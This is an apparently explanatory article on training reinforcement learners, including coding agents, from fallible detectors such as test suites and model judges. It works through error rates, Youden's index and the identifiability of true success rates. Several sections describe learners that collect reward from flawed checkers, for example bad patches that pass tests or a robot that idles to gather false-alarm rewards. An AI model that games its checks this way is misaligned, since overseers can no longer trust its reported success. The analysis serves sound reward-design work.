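# Training a learner to bring about events that are observed only with uncertainty

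## Rewarding an event that only a fallible detector sees

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the learner, by trial and error. The learner acts in an environment, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) describes a policy as a probability distribution over actions given the current state, and training as a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Developers used reinforcement learning to train the Go-playing program AlphaGo and now use it to train large language models.

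Choosing the source of the reward is awkward when the designer wants an event that nobody sees directly, such as a bug being removed from a program, a patient recovering or a room becoming clean. In any one attempt the event either occurs or does not, and p is its probability under a given policy. The designer has to rely on a detector, which may be a sensor, a test suite, a human evaluator or another model. The detector gives a verdict of 1 for "it happened" or 0 for "it did not", and the learner's reward depends only on that verdict. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction between "true" and "observed" reward in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, and El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) treat the observed reward as a noisy view of a hidden true reward in *Noise-corrected GRPO*.

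The running example is a company that wants to reward a coding agent, a language model that edits software, whenever it fixes a bug. The detector is a test suite, a set of small programs that run the edited code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The suite tries only some inputs, so a patch can pass and leave the bug in place. The suite can also fail a good patch, for instance if it accepts only one output format. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such detectors, notes that a checker that compares text can reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2".

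### Wrong verdicts, missing verdicts and probabilities

A detector can leave the designer uncertain in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The plainest is a wrong verdict. The tests pass and the bug is still there, or the tests fail and the bug is gone.

Sometimes there is no verdict, because the test machine crashed or the reviewer went home. *Monitored Markov decision processes* model this case formally by adding a "monitor" that may hide the reward from the learner. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The learner stops seeing rewards, but the task hasn't changed, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. The model therefore uses a separate symbol for "unobserved". If a designer records a missing verdict as 0 instead, the learner is trained as if the bug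 was not fixed, even though nobody knows whether it was.

The detector may also supply a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a simulated office with 108 grid cells, two of which hold a coffee machine. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee in the cell. When it fires, the probability that the agent is at a coffee machine is only 0.65.

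Suppose the agent makes 10,800 visits spread evenly over the cells. It is at the coffee machine on 200 of them, and the sensor fires on 198 of those. On the other 10,600 visits, the sensor fires wrongly 106 times. So 198 of the 304 firings are genuine, or about 0.65. This probability depends on how often the agent is at the coffee machine as well as on the sensor, and learning changes how often the agent is there. Once the agent spends half its time at the machine, a firing of the same sensor is genuine with probability 0.99. A designer who uses these probabilities as rewards therefore has to keep the base rate behind them up to date.

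### Two error rates and one equation

A detector that gives yes-or-no verdicts has two error rates. The false-alarm rate α, often called the false-positive rate, is the probability of verdict 1 when the event did not happen. The miss rate β, often called the false-negative rate, is the probability of verdict 0 when it did.

From these comes a third number, Youden's index:

J = 1 − α − β

The detector fires with frequency 1 − β when the event happened, so J is how much more often it fires when the event happened than when it did not. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses J to sort the checkers that reward language models. At J = 1 the checker is perfect. At J = 0 it fires equally often on good and bad solutions, so its verdict carries no information. Below 0 it is misleading, because it fires more often on bad solutions than on good ones.

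The average verdict now follows in two steps. Verdict 1 can arise from an event that the detector caught, with probability p(1 − β), or from a non-event that set off a false alarm, with probability (1 − p)α. Adding them and collecting the terms in p gives

expected verdict = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α = α + J·p

El Mansouri and colleagues derive this equation for rewards in language-model training, and Gupta and Joshi take it as the common model behind much of the work they survey. The equation describes a straight line that rises from α when the event never happens to 1 − β when it always does.

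Suppose the company's test suite has α = 0.20 and β = 0.10, so J = 0.70, and the agent fixes 40% of the bugs. Out of 1,000 bugs, it fixes 400, and the tests pass 360 of those patches. The tests also pass 120 of the 600 patches that don't fix the bug. The pass rate is 48%, which equals 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.40. A quarter of the 480 rewarded patches leave the bug in place.

These error rates are realistic. The table applies the equation to three detectors of correct mathematics answers, using the error rates that Gupta and Joshi report and assuming in each case that 40% of the answers are truly correct.

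| Detector | α | β | J | Share of verdicts that are 1 when p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite in the running example | 20% | 10% | 0.70 | 48% |
| Rule-based answer checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 36% |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 54% |
| Learned reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 26% |

The same true success rate would show up as anything from 26% to 54%. The last two detectors have similar values of J and err in opposite directions, so J alone does not tell a designer whether a reported rate is too high or too low. (Researchers measured the reward model on wrong answers made by corrupting right ones, which may flatter its false-alarm rate.)

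### Why the errors do not average out

Collecting more data does not remove a detector's errors the way it removes noise that averages to zero. If a thermometer reads up to a degree high or low, equally often, the average of a thousand readings is very close to the true temperature. A million test runs give a very precise pass rate of 48%, but the true rate is 40%.

The expected verdict differs from p by α(1 − p) − βp, because false alarms add to the count and misses subtract from it. In the running example, the two cancel only if the agent fixes exactly two thirds of the bugs. The pass rate is too high below that point and too low above it. For example, an agent that fixes 90% of bugs passes only 83% of the time. The bias therefore changes as the agent improves, and subtracting a fixed number will not remove it. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work on noisy rewards had to assume that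 errors averaged out to zero, and Everitt and colleagues say that corrupt reward is a harder problem than noisy reward because that assumption fails.

If α and β stay fixed and J is positive, a higher true rate still always yields a higher pass rate, though the gain may look smaller than it is. If an agent improves by ten points, from fixing 40% of bugs to fixing 50%, its pass rate rises by seven, from 48% to 55%.

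Averaging over the bad patches for a single bug can also mislead. "α = 0.20" might mean that every bad patch has a one-in-five chance of passing, independently on each attempt, or that one bad patch in five always passes and the rest never do. For a fixed mix of patches, both readings give the same 48%. Test suites mostly fit the second reading. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that a suite which accepts a wrong program accepts it on every run, so that program is always rewarded. Rerunning the suite therefore gives the designer no new information about that program.

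Zhang also cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These percentages measure how many tasks are flawed. They don't give the false-alarm rate, which is how often the tasks accept an agent's bad patches, because that depends on which patches the agent writes.

### The verdict as a noisy label

Much of the mathematics here comes from the older problem of supervised learning with noisy labels. A program learns to classify examples, such as emails as spam or not, from labels people have attached, and some of those labels are wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) studies class-conditional noise, in which each label flips independently with a probability that depends only on whether the true label is positive or negative. The learner sees only the resulting labels.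 The paper requires the two flip probabilities to sum to less than 1, which is the condition J > 0.

The event corresponds to the true label, the detector's verdict to the noisy label, and α and β to the flip probabilities. Wang and colleagues used this correspondence to apply the theory to reinforcement learning, with a table of flip probabilities for rewards that can take more than two values. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) studies the same kind of table when its entries may differ from one example to the next.

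The analogy fails in one respect. Natarajan and colleagues assume that the examples come from a fixed distribution, and training a spam filter has no influence on which emails people sent. A coding agent, however, writes the patches that the tests judge. Training is meant to change p, but it also changes the mix of bad patches. If some kinds of bad patch pass more easily than others, α changes too.

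This happens in practice. Gupta and Joshi report on a checker without an answer key whose rate of correctly rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the answers got stronger, which means α rose from 0.32 to 0.83. With the running example's miss rate of 0.10, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07, making the verdict nearly useless.

So it matters whether a result assumes constant error rates or behaviour-dependent errors. Under constant error rates, α and β stay the same regardless of the situation or what the learner does. Under behaviour-dependent errors, at least one of them varies with the situation or the learner's actions. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira et al., 2026) found that when errors are behaviour-dependent, neither J nor an overall error rate is a good guide to how training will go.

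### Conflicting symbols

Papers in this literature differ on which error each symbol stands for, and two of the conventions are exact opposites, so readers should check a paper's definitions before using its formulas.

| Source | False-alarm rate (α) | Miss rate (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | δ_FP | δ_FN |
| El Mansouri and colleagues; Gupta and Joshi | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ |
| Natarajan and colleagues | ρ₋₁ | ρ₊₁ |
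| Wang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | e₋ | e₊ |
| Parac and colleagues | 1 − specificity | 1 − sensitivity |

The plus sign in ρ⁺ marks a wrongly positive verdict, but in ρ₊₁ and e₊ it marks a truly positive case that received the wrong label. Swapping the two rates leaves J unchanged, so the mistake is hard to notice. In the running example, solving for the true fix rate with the rates swapped gives (0.48 − 0.10)/0.70, about 54%, instead of 40%. Rad and colleagues also use p for the probability of a bad solution, so their version of the equation slopes downwards.

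### Identifiable and observationally equivalent

Solving for the true fix rate was possible because α and β were given. Without them, the pass rate may not determine the true fix rate. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, the distribution of observations determines it uniquely. Liu and colleagues define this for a model's parameters, requiring that different values always produce different distributions of observations. Two hypotheses that predict exactly the same observations are observationally equivalent, and no amount of further data of the same kind can distinguish them.

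If the company knows that α = 0.20 and β = 0.10 and sees a pass rate of 48%, then p is identifiable. The only value that fits is p = (0.48 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.40.

Different combinations of the detector's false-positive rate (α), its false-negative rate (β) and the event's true rate (p) can produce the same pass rate, so they can't be told apart from the pass rate alone. For example, the pass rate is 48% both when α = 0.20, β = 0.10 and p = 0.40, and when α = 0, β = 0.20 and p = 0.60.

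Liu and colleagues describe a starker pair of possibilities, both of which would make the detector give verdict 1 in 70% of cases. In one, the event always happens and the detector misses it 30% of the time. In the other, the event happens 70% of the time, and the detector has a miss rate of 0.10 and a false-alarm rate of 0.233.

Everitt and colleagues construct the most damaging kind of pair. They start with any true reward between 0 and 1 and any account of how the detector distorts it. They then invert the reward, so that 1 becomes 0, and reverse the account of the distortion to match. The learner observes exactly the same thing under both hypotheses. In the running example, the inverted hypothesis is that the agent fixes 60% of bugs and the tests pass most of the failures, with α = 0.90 and β = 0.80. The pass rate is 0.90 − 0.70 × 0.60, which is again 48%.

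How much it matters that two hypotheses predict the same observations depends on what the designer needs to decide. van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, show that if no single action is best under both hypotheses, some worst-case loss remains however much data arrives. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) similarly defines a problem as solvable when some policy is optimal under every reward function that the learner cannot tell apart from the true one. The upside-down pair fails this test, since the best policy under one hypothesis is the worst under the other. With the pair whose fix rates are 40% and 60%, a company could not report its true fix rate to a customer, but it could still pick the better of two agents if the same suite judged both with the same constant error rates, because the choice would be the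 same under either hypothesis.

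## Deciding how much of the objective must be recovered

A designer should decide what the recovered objective will be used for before estimating any error rate. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a test that applies to any use, not only choosing a policy. The data are sufficient for a use if every reward function that fits them gives the same answer.

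Some uses require only ranking policies by how often the event happens. Others require deciding whether a probability is above a threshold, such as whether a patch is more likely than not to work, or weighing a success against a cost on a common scale. Unknown error rates affect each of these uses differently.

### When a ranking is enough

If the error rates are constant, J is positive and each attempt gets one verdict, the rate of positive verdicts rises with the event rate. If the event has probability p₁ under one policy and p₂ under another, their rates of positive verdicts differ by J·(p₁ − p₂), because α cancels. A learner that only needs to maximise the event's frequency can therefore find the best policy even if α and β are unknown.

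Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small language model to write Python while randomly flipping some of the test suite's verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems at the first attempt. After training, it solved 18.6% with the running example's error rates (α = 0.20 and β = 0.10), compared with 20.8% when no verdicts were flipped. At J = 0 it solved 13.4%, little better than before training, and at J = −0.1 it solved only 0.16%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) covers a wider grid of error rates. In the ten settings where J was at least 0.55, the peak test score stayed between 0.887 and 0.906, while at J = 0 it was 0.781. Small differences between these scores mean little, because each setting used a single random seed and peak scores overstate how well an unstable run performed.

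The size of J still affects how much data the designer needs. A ten-point gain in the fix rate appears as only seven points on the company's suite, so confirming it takes about twice as many trials for the same confidence.

Scores that rank outcomes correctly can still rank policies incorrectly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model, a network trained to score answers, only has to put the answers in the right order. That is enough when a system samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, but not when the learner chooses between policies whose outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a complete fix is worth 1, a partial fix 0.5 and a failure 0, and the detector scores them 1, 0.9 and 0, which is the right order. A policy that always produces a partial fix has a true value of 0.5 but an average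 score of 0.9. A policy that produces a complete fix 70% of the time and otherwise fails has a true value and an average score of 0.7. The learner therefore picks the first policy, even though it is worse.

A yes-or-no event avoids this problem because, with only two outcomes, any change to their values that preserves their order amounts to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

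### Weighing the event against a cost

Suppose the coding agent has a careful method that fixes 90% of bugs and a quick one that fixes 50%. The careful method uses extra computing time, which the company values at 0.35 of a fixed bug. The test suite has its usual error rates.

| Method | True fix rate | Cost | Fix rate minus cost | Pass rate | Pass rate minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
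| Quick | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The careful method is better, but a learner rewarded on verdicts chooses the quick one. J reduces the benefit of the careful method from 0.40 to 0.28 but leaves its cost unchanged, so the learner makes this mistake whenever the cost is between 0.28 and 0.40. False alarms don't affect the choice, because they add the same 0.20 to both pass rates.

The designer needs J but not α to repair the comparison. Multiplying the cost by 0.70 gives 0.245, and the careful method then wins, 0.585 to 0.55. Correcting the payout for each verdict has the same effect. The estimate of J doesn't have to be exact. In this example, any value below 0.80 leads to the right choice, although a value that is far too low would make the learner accept methods that cost more than they are worth.

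Developers of language models often add a penalty of this kind, called a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting version. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, training without the penalty moves toward the same end point at any positive J, but more slowly when J is small. Adding the penalty makes the end point depend on J.

The effect can be large. Under the usual form of the penalty, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of each answer by e^(reward / penalty weight). Suppose an agent starts out fixing 40% of bugs and the penalty weight is 0.5. It would end up fixing 83% if rewarded for the event itself, but 73% if rewarded on verdicts with J = 0.70. Multiplying the weight by J restores the intended 83%.

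### Episodes that the learner can prolong

Some detectors report after every step. For example, a robot might have to close a valve while a sensor checks at each step whether the valve has just closed. Each attempt, or episode, ends when the valve closes or after 100 steps. The sensor has a false-alarm rate of 2% per step and a miss rate of 10%, so J is 0.88, better than the test suite's.

A robot that closes the valve at the tenth step earns an average reward of 0.9 for closing it and 9 × 0.02 = 0.18 from false alarms in the nine steps before, for a total of 1.08. A robot that idles for the full 100 steps earns 100 × 0.02 = 2.0. Idling earns more reward whenever the time limit is longer than 54 steps.

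Here α no longer cancels, because each policy collects false alarms in proportion to the length of its episodes. If the designer subtracts 0.02 from the reward at every step, idling earns nothing on average and closing the valve earns 0.88, which is J. But any error in α adds up over the episode. Suppose a harder task needs all 100 steps and the designer subtracts 0.03 instead of 0.02. Completing the task then earns −0.12 on average. If the robot can also give up after one step, that earns −0.01, so giving up becomes the better policy.

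A designer who doesn't know α can change the episodes instead. The advantage of idling disappears if each episode has only one verdict, or if the sensor and the rewards keep running until step 100 whatever the robot does. With the second change, a robot that closes the valve continues to collect rewards from false alarms for another 90 steps and earns 2.88, against 2.0 for idling.

Researchers have met the same failure in imitation learning, where a network rewards each step according to how closely it resembles an expert's behaviour. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that when every step's reward was positive, agents failed the task in all the test environments and their episodes always ran to the time limit. When every step's reward was negative, agents in an environment with several ways to end an episode finished sooner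 but succeeded less often. Like rewards from false alarms, these rewards accumulated at each step regardless of success. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a three-state task that exposes this flaw. The agent can shuttle between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode, and the reward for each step is +1 in one version and −1 in the other.

### Acting only above a threshold

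Suppose the company merges a patch automatically only if the patch is likelier than not to fix the bug. It has trained a model on past test results to predict each patch's probability of passing. A patch with a fix probability of t passes with probability α + J·t, so the cut-off of one half for fixing corresponds to a cut-off for passing of

α + J/2 = (1 + α − β)/2

With the suite's error rates, the cut-off for the chance of passing is 55%. A patch with a 52% chance of passing has only a 46% chance of fixing the bug, so the company should hold it back. If the suite instead had α = 0 and β = 0.20, which fit the overall pass rate of 48% equally well, the cut-off would be 40% and the same patch would have a 65% chance of fixing the bug. The designer needs only the difference between α and β to set the cut-off.

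A designer can rarely identify the Bayes classifier, the best possible classifier, without knowing the error rates. This classifier assigns every case to its most likely class. In *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates*, Bakshi and Maity (2023) prove that when the error rates are unknown, it is identifiable only if there are exactly two classes and they are equally common. This holds even if the error rates are constant and the share of cases in each class is known.

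The proof for two classes takes a few lines. Write p for the overall fix rate, which the company knows, and q for the overall pass rate, which it observes. Since q = α + J·p, it follows that J = (q − α)/p. Putting this into the cut-off α + J/2 gives

cut-off = [q + α(2p − 1)] / 2p

Only α is unknown. Its multiplier, 2p − 1, is zero only when p is one half. In the running example, p = 0.40 and q = 0.48, so the cut-off is 0.60 − 0.25α. These two rates are compatible with any α from 0.133, where the miss rate is zero, to 0.48, where J is zero. The cut-off could therefore be anywhere between 0.48 and 0.567, and the company cannot classify patches in that range.

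The case p = ½ is special because we can compare a patch with the average without knowing the error rates. If a patch has fix probability p(x) and pass probability q(x), then q(x) − q = J·(p(x) − p), so a patch that passes more often than average also fixes the bug more often than average. When exactly half of all patches work, fixing the bug more often than average is the same as being more likely than not to fix it.

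Equal shares don't help when there are three or more classes, such as "fixed", "partly fixed" and "not fixed". Bakshi and Maity take a table of error rates that fits the data and rotate three of the class labels. Because the classes are equally common, the new table fits just as well, but it puts cases into different classes.

The exception for two equal classes is hard to use because, as Bakshi and Maity point out, nobody can check from the verdicts alone whether the classes are equally common. In their simulation, a method built for equal classes matched a classifier trained on true labels once it had 2,500 examples, but when 35% of cases were positive, a gap remained even with large samples. A learner's success rate also changes during training, so it will not stay at one half. However, the proof lets α vary more freely than real data may allow. No kind of patch can pass less often than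 α, so if one kind almost never passes, α must be small, which narrows the range of possible cut-offs.

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, study two goals that a classifier can be trained for without knowing how often the labels are wrong. One is AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which depends only on ranking. The other is the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates on positive and negative cases, which a classifier minimises by separating cases with an above-average probability of being positive from those below the average. For both goals, they show that the same classifier is best for noisy and true labels if training uses a symmetric loss, one where the losses of a score and its opposite always add up to the same constant. Other losses add terms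 that can change which classifier is best. However, a classifier trained with a symmetric loss doesn't estimate the probability that a case is positive, so it can't support a rule such as "merge only above 90%".

### Error rates that differ between cases

All of this assumed constant error rates. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let both rates depend on the case x, so that

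q(x) = α(x) + J(x)·p(x)

They require J(x) to be positive for every case. That condition alone protects neither the ranking nor any threshold.

Suppose the detector is equally likely to err in either direction on a given case, so that α(x) and β(x) both equal some f(x) below one half. The equation then becomes

q(x) − ½ = (1 − 2f(x))·(p(x) − ½)

Since the multiplier is positive, a case passes more than half the time exactly when the event is more likely than not, so the designer can use the one-half threshold without knowing f. Menon and colleagues also bound how much accuracy is lost on the true labels when training is imperfect. If f never exceeds 0.4, a classifier that is one percentage point below the best possible accuracy on the noisy labels is at most five points below the best possible on the true labels.

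Any threshold other than 1/2 shifts with f(x). A true threshold of t becomes t + f(x)(1 − 2t), so 0.9 becomes 0.82 where f(x) is 0.1 and 0.66 where f(x) is 0.3.

The ranking of methods can also be wrong, which matters more to a reinforcement learner. Suppose that rewriting a whole module fixes 90% of bugs, but the test suite fails 40% of correct rewrites and passes 40% of incorrect ones. A small patch fixes 70% of bugs, and both error rates are 5%. The rewrites then pass 58% of the time and the small patches 68%. Both pass rates correctly show that the method works more often than not, but a learner that maximises passes will choose small patches, the worse method.

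Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking survives if the detector errs most where p(x) is close to one half and less as p(x) moves away in either direction. The miss rate minus the false-alarm rate must also not grow as p(x) rises. Human reviewers may roughly fit these conditions, since they make more mistakes on close calls. A test suite that never exercises one part of a program does not fit them, because its errors depend on where the bug is rather than on how close the call is.

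| Pattern of errors (J positive for every case) | Ranking | One-half threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, α and β equal | Survives | Survives |
| Constant, α and β different | Survives | Moves to (1 + α − β)/2 |
| Varies by case, α(x) and β(x) equal | Can fail | Survives |
| Varies by case, largest for close calls, with the condition on α(x) and β(x) | Survives | Survives if α(x) and β(x) are equal |
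| Varies by case in any other way | Can fail | Can fail |

### Reward changes that leave the best policy alone

The failures over costs and episode length both fit a general account of which changes to a reward are harmless. Skalse and colleagues catalogue these changes for tasks with many steps, in which an action a takes the learner from a state s to a next state s′. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, just below 1, for every step it is delayed.

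Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which gives each state a numerical potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. Along an endless sequence of moves, these additions cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which no policy can affect. The designer can also move reward between the possible results of an action, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution.

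*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. A wider set of changes preserves the optimal policy but not necessarily the whole order. Skalse and colleagues advise keeping the whole order where possible, because training often stops short of the optimum.

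A single yes-or-no verdict at the end of each attempt passes this test, since it multiplies the event's reward by J and adds α to every policy's total. Including costs in the reward changes this, because J multiplies only the event's part.

Adding α at every step can change the optimal policy when the learner's actions affect episode length. The addition is a form of potential shaping in which every state has the potential −α/(1 − γ), which is −2 when α = 0.02 and γ = 0.99. In an endless task, every policy collects false alarms worth a discounted total of 2, so they don't affect which policy is best. But Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in any state that ends the episode. A robot that ends the episode by closing the valve loses the remaining false-alarm rewards, and receives nothing to offset that loss. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*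 (2023) likewise traces the problem to a leftover term that depends on the state in which the episode ends and can change the optimal policy.

Some training methods reward a policy for keeping its actions varied. Skalse and colleagues show that the policies these methods produce are sensitive to the scale of the reward, as with the KL penalty. The designer therefore needs J for these methods even if the task has no explicit costs.

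The other limit is that a recovered reward may not be reusable in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to either of two results with equal chance. A reward of 1 for the first and 0 for the second gives the action an average reward of 0.5. The reverse gives the same average, so both rewards lead to the same policy. In a new environment where the first result happens 90% of the time, the action is worth 0.9 under one reward and 0.1 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if data cannot distinguish such rewards, it may provide almost no information about the right behaviour wherever the new environment works differently.

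### What each use requires

Except in the last two rows, the table assumes a yes-or-no event, constant error rates and a positive J. Where the table requires an error rate, the designer has to measure it or get it from outside evidence.

| Intended use | What else the designer must know |
|---|---|
| Find the policy under which the event happens most often, with one verdict per attempt | Nothing |
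| Tell whether the event is likelier than average in a given case | Nothing |
| Weigh the event against costs, a KL penalty or a bonus for varied actions | J |
| Pay at every step when episodes differ in length | α, with an error much smaller than J divided by the number of steps; J as well if there are costs |
| Act only if the event is likelier than not | α − β, or that the event happens in exactly half of all cases |
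| Act only if the event's probability exceeds some other level | α and β |
| Report the event's true rate | α and β |
| Choose between gambles with more than two possible outcomes | How the average score for each outcome compares with its true worth |
| Reuse a learned reward in an environment that works differently | The reward for each result of an action, not just the action's average |

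## Checking whether the verdicts identify the true event rate

A designer who needs α, β or J would like to estimate them from the verdicts, which are plentiful and easy to obtain. We can check whether this is possible by supposing that the designer has unlimited verdicts, and so knows every pass rate exactly, and counting the explanations that still fit.

Suppose the company's bugs come in two types and the error rates are constant. The tests pass on 76% of the agent's patches for type-A bugs and 34% of those for type-B bugs. At least four explanations fit these figures exactly.

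| Explanation | Fix rate, type A | Fix rate, type B | α | β | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Perfect tests | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Certain outcomes | 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Inverted | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.70 |

Each row satisfies the equation for the expected verdict. For type A, Certain outcomes gives 0.34 + 0.42 × 1 = 0.76, and Inverted gives 0.90 − 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.76. The four explanations differ on whether the agent ever fixes a type-B bug. Inverted reverses the objective, as in the upside-down hypotheses that Everitt and colleagues construct.

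Many other combinations of α and β also fit the pass rates. If J is positive, every pass rate lies between α and 1 − β, so α can be anything from 0 to 0.34 and β anything from 0 to 0.24. Every combination in these ranges gives fix rates between 0 and 1.

### A product does not fix its factors

The error rates form a small matrix, with one column for each true outcome:

| | Bug fixed | Bug not fixed |
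|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 1 − β | α |
| Tests fail | β | 1 − α |

Call this matrix T. Multiplying it by the true distribution, which is p for "fixed" and 1 − p for "not fixed", gives the distribution of verdicts:

verdict distribution = T × true distribution

The same equation holds for any number of outcomes, with a larger error matrix T. The designer sees only the product of T and the true distribution, and many pairs of factors have the same product. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) show this in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* by splitting T into the product of two matrices, T₁ and T₂. The verdicts fit equally well if the detector's error matrix is T₁ and the outcomes' distribution is T₂ times the true one.

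In the example, the agent's fix rates under Ordinary errors are 80% and 20%. The Certain outcomes case moves that chance from the agent's work into the detector. The detector's matrix is then the Ordinary errors matrix multiplied by a second matrix with entries 0.8 and 0.2. The J of a product is the product of the J's, so J falls from 0.70 to 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. The Perfect tests case instead puts all the chance in the agent's work.

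Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021) note in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* that every error matrix except the identity matrix, which represents a perfect detector, has at least two such splits and possibly infinitely many. Even the identity matrix can be split into a swap of the two labels and a swap back, and that kind of split produces Inverted. Choosing between the factors requires information from outside the verdicts.

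### Knowing the error rates, or only the sign of J

Knowing α and β helps most directly. If they are 0.20 and 0.10, only Ordinary errors remains possible. We could plausibly know these values when someone has compared the detector with clean labels on the same kinds of patches.

The correction doesn't help if J is zero, and it misleads if the error rates were measured on different patches. Suppose the company measured α = 0.20 on last year's agent, but the new agent's bad patches pass 30% of the time. The company would report fix rates of 80% and 20% when the true rates were 77% and 7%, overstating its success on type-B bugs threefold. The verdicts provide only a partial check on the error rates. With α = 0.20 and β = 0.10, every pass rate must lie between 20% and 90%. If patches for a third type of bug passed 12% of the time, the error rates would have to be wrong for that type, but a pass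 rate inside the range doesn't show that they are right.

Knowing one error rate still helps. If the company knows that the suite never passes a bad patch, α is zero and each pass rate is the true rate multiplied by 1 − β. The company can then calculate that the agent fixes type-A bugs 0.76/0.34, or about 2.2, times as often as type-B bugs, without knowing β. The true rate for type A could still be anywhere from 76% to 100%.

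A much weaker assumption is that J is positive. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, describe this as meaning that, in a sense, most labels are correct on average. The assumption rules out Inverted and every other explanation with negative J, so the company knows that the agent does better on type A. It also limits the fix rates to 64–100% for type A and 0–45% for type B, so the company knows that a type-A patch is more likely than not to work and a type-B patch is not. That is partly luck. With pass rates of 60% and 50%, the limits would be 20–100% and 0–83%, and the company could not tell whether a patch of either type was more likely than not to work.

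It is easy to believe that J is positive for a detector that someone built for the purpose and tested. That assumption is less safe when J is close to zero, or when nobody has agreed what a signal means. The verdicts can't test it, because replacing p by 1 − p, α by 1 − β and β by 1 − α in any explanation reverses the sign of J and fits the verdicts equally well.

For events with more than two outcomes, researchers usually assume that each true outcome produces its own label more often than any other label. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still relies on a condition of this kind and also assumes constant error rates.

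### Cases whose outcome is certain

An anchor point is a case in which one outcome has probability 1. The pass rate is 1 − β if the bug is certainly fixed and α if it is certainly not fixed. One anchor point of each kind therefore identifies both error rates, which in turn identify every fix rate.

The company can try to make its own anchor points by running the suite on patches that engineers have proved correct and on patches that only change a comment. But these tests give the relevant error rates only if the rates are constant across patches. A comment-only patch leaves the original failing test failing, so it will almost never pass, while a bad patch that handles just the tested inputs will often pass. If the company estimated α from comment-only patches, it would conclude that α is close to zero and overstate the fix rate.

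Often nobody knows which cases are anchor points. The common method assumes that they exist and takes them to be the cases with the highest predicted probability of each verdict. In the example, the extreme probabilities are 76% and 34%, so the method returns Certain outcomes. If Ordinary errors is true, the company estimates α as 0.34 instead of 0.20 and β as 0.24 instead of 0.10.

With exact pass rates and constant errors, this method can only overstate the error rates, because the lowest pass rate is never below α and the highest is never above 1 − β. With finite data it can also understate them. Zhang and colleagues point out that neural networks trained on noisy labels tend to predict probabilities that are too extreme.

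More varied cases can lower the upper limits on the error rates. If the suite passes 88% of patches for a third type of bug, β can be at most 0.12, which rules out Certain outcomes. But varied cases can't show that the error rates are above zero, because Perfect tests fits any set of pass rates.

When there are three or more outcomes, a weaker condition is enough. Li and colleagues prove that the error matrix is identifiable if the cases are "sufficiently scattered". With three outcomes, each case is a point inside or on the edge of a triangle whose corners stand for certainty of "fixed", "partly fixed" and "not fixed". The cases must surround the circle that touches all three sides, and a further condition rules out rotated versions of the triangle. No case has to be at a corner, but each side must have some cases on it, and for those cases one outcome is impossible. The true error matrix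 then corresponds to the smallest triangle that encloses all the verdict probabilities. With only two outcomes, the condition reduces to having anchor points, so it is no easier to meet for a yes-or-no reward.

### Mutual irreducibility

Blanchard and colleagues put the condition on whole groups of cases instead of single ones. In their version, the mix of bugs the agent fixed and the mix it failed to fix must be mutually irreducible, which means that neither can be written as a blend of the other and something else.

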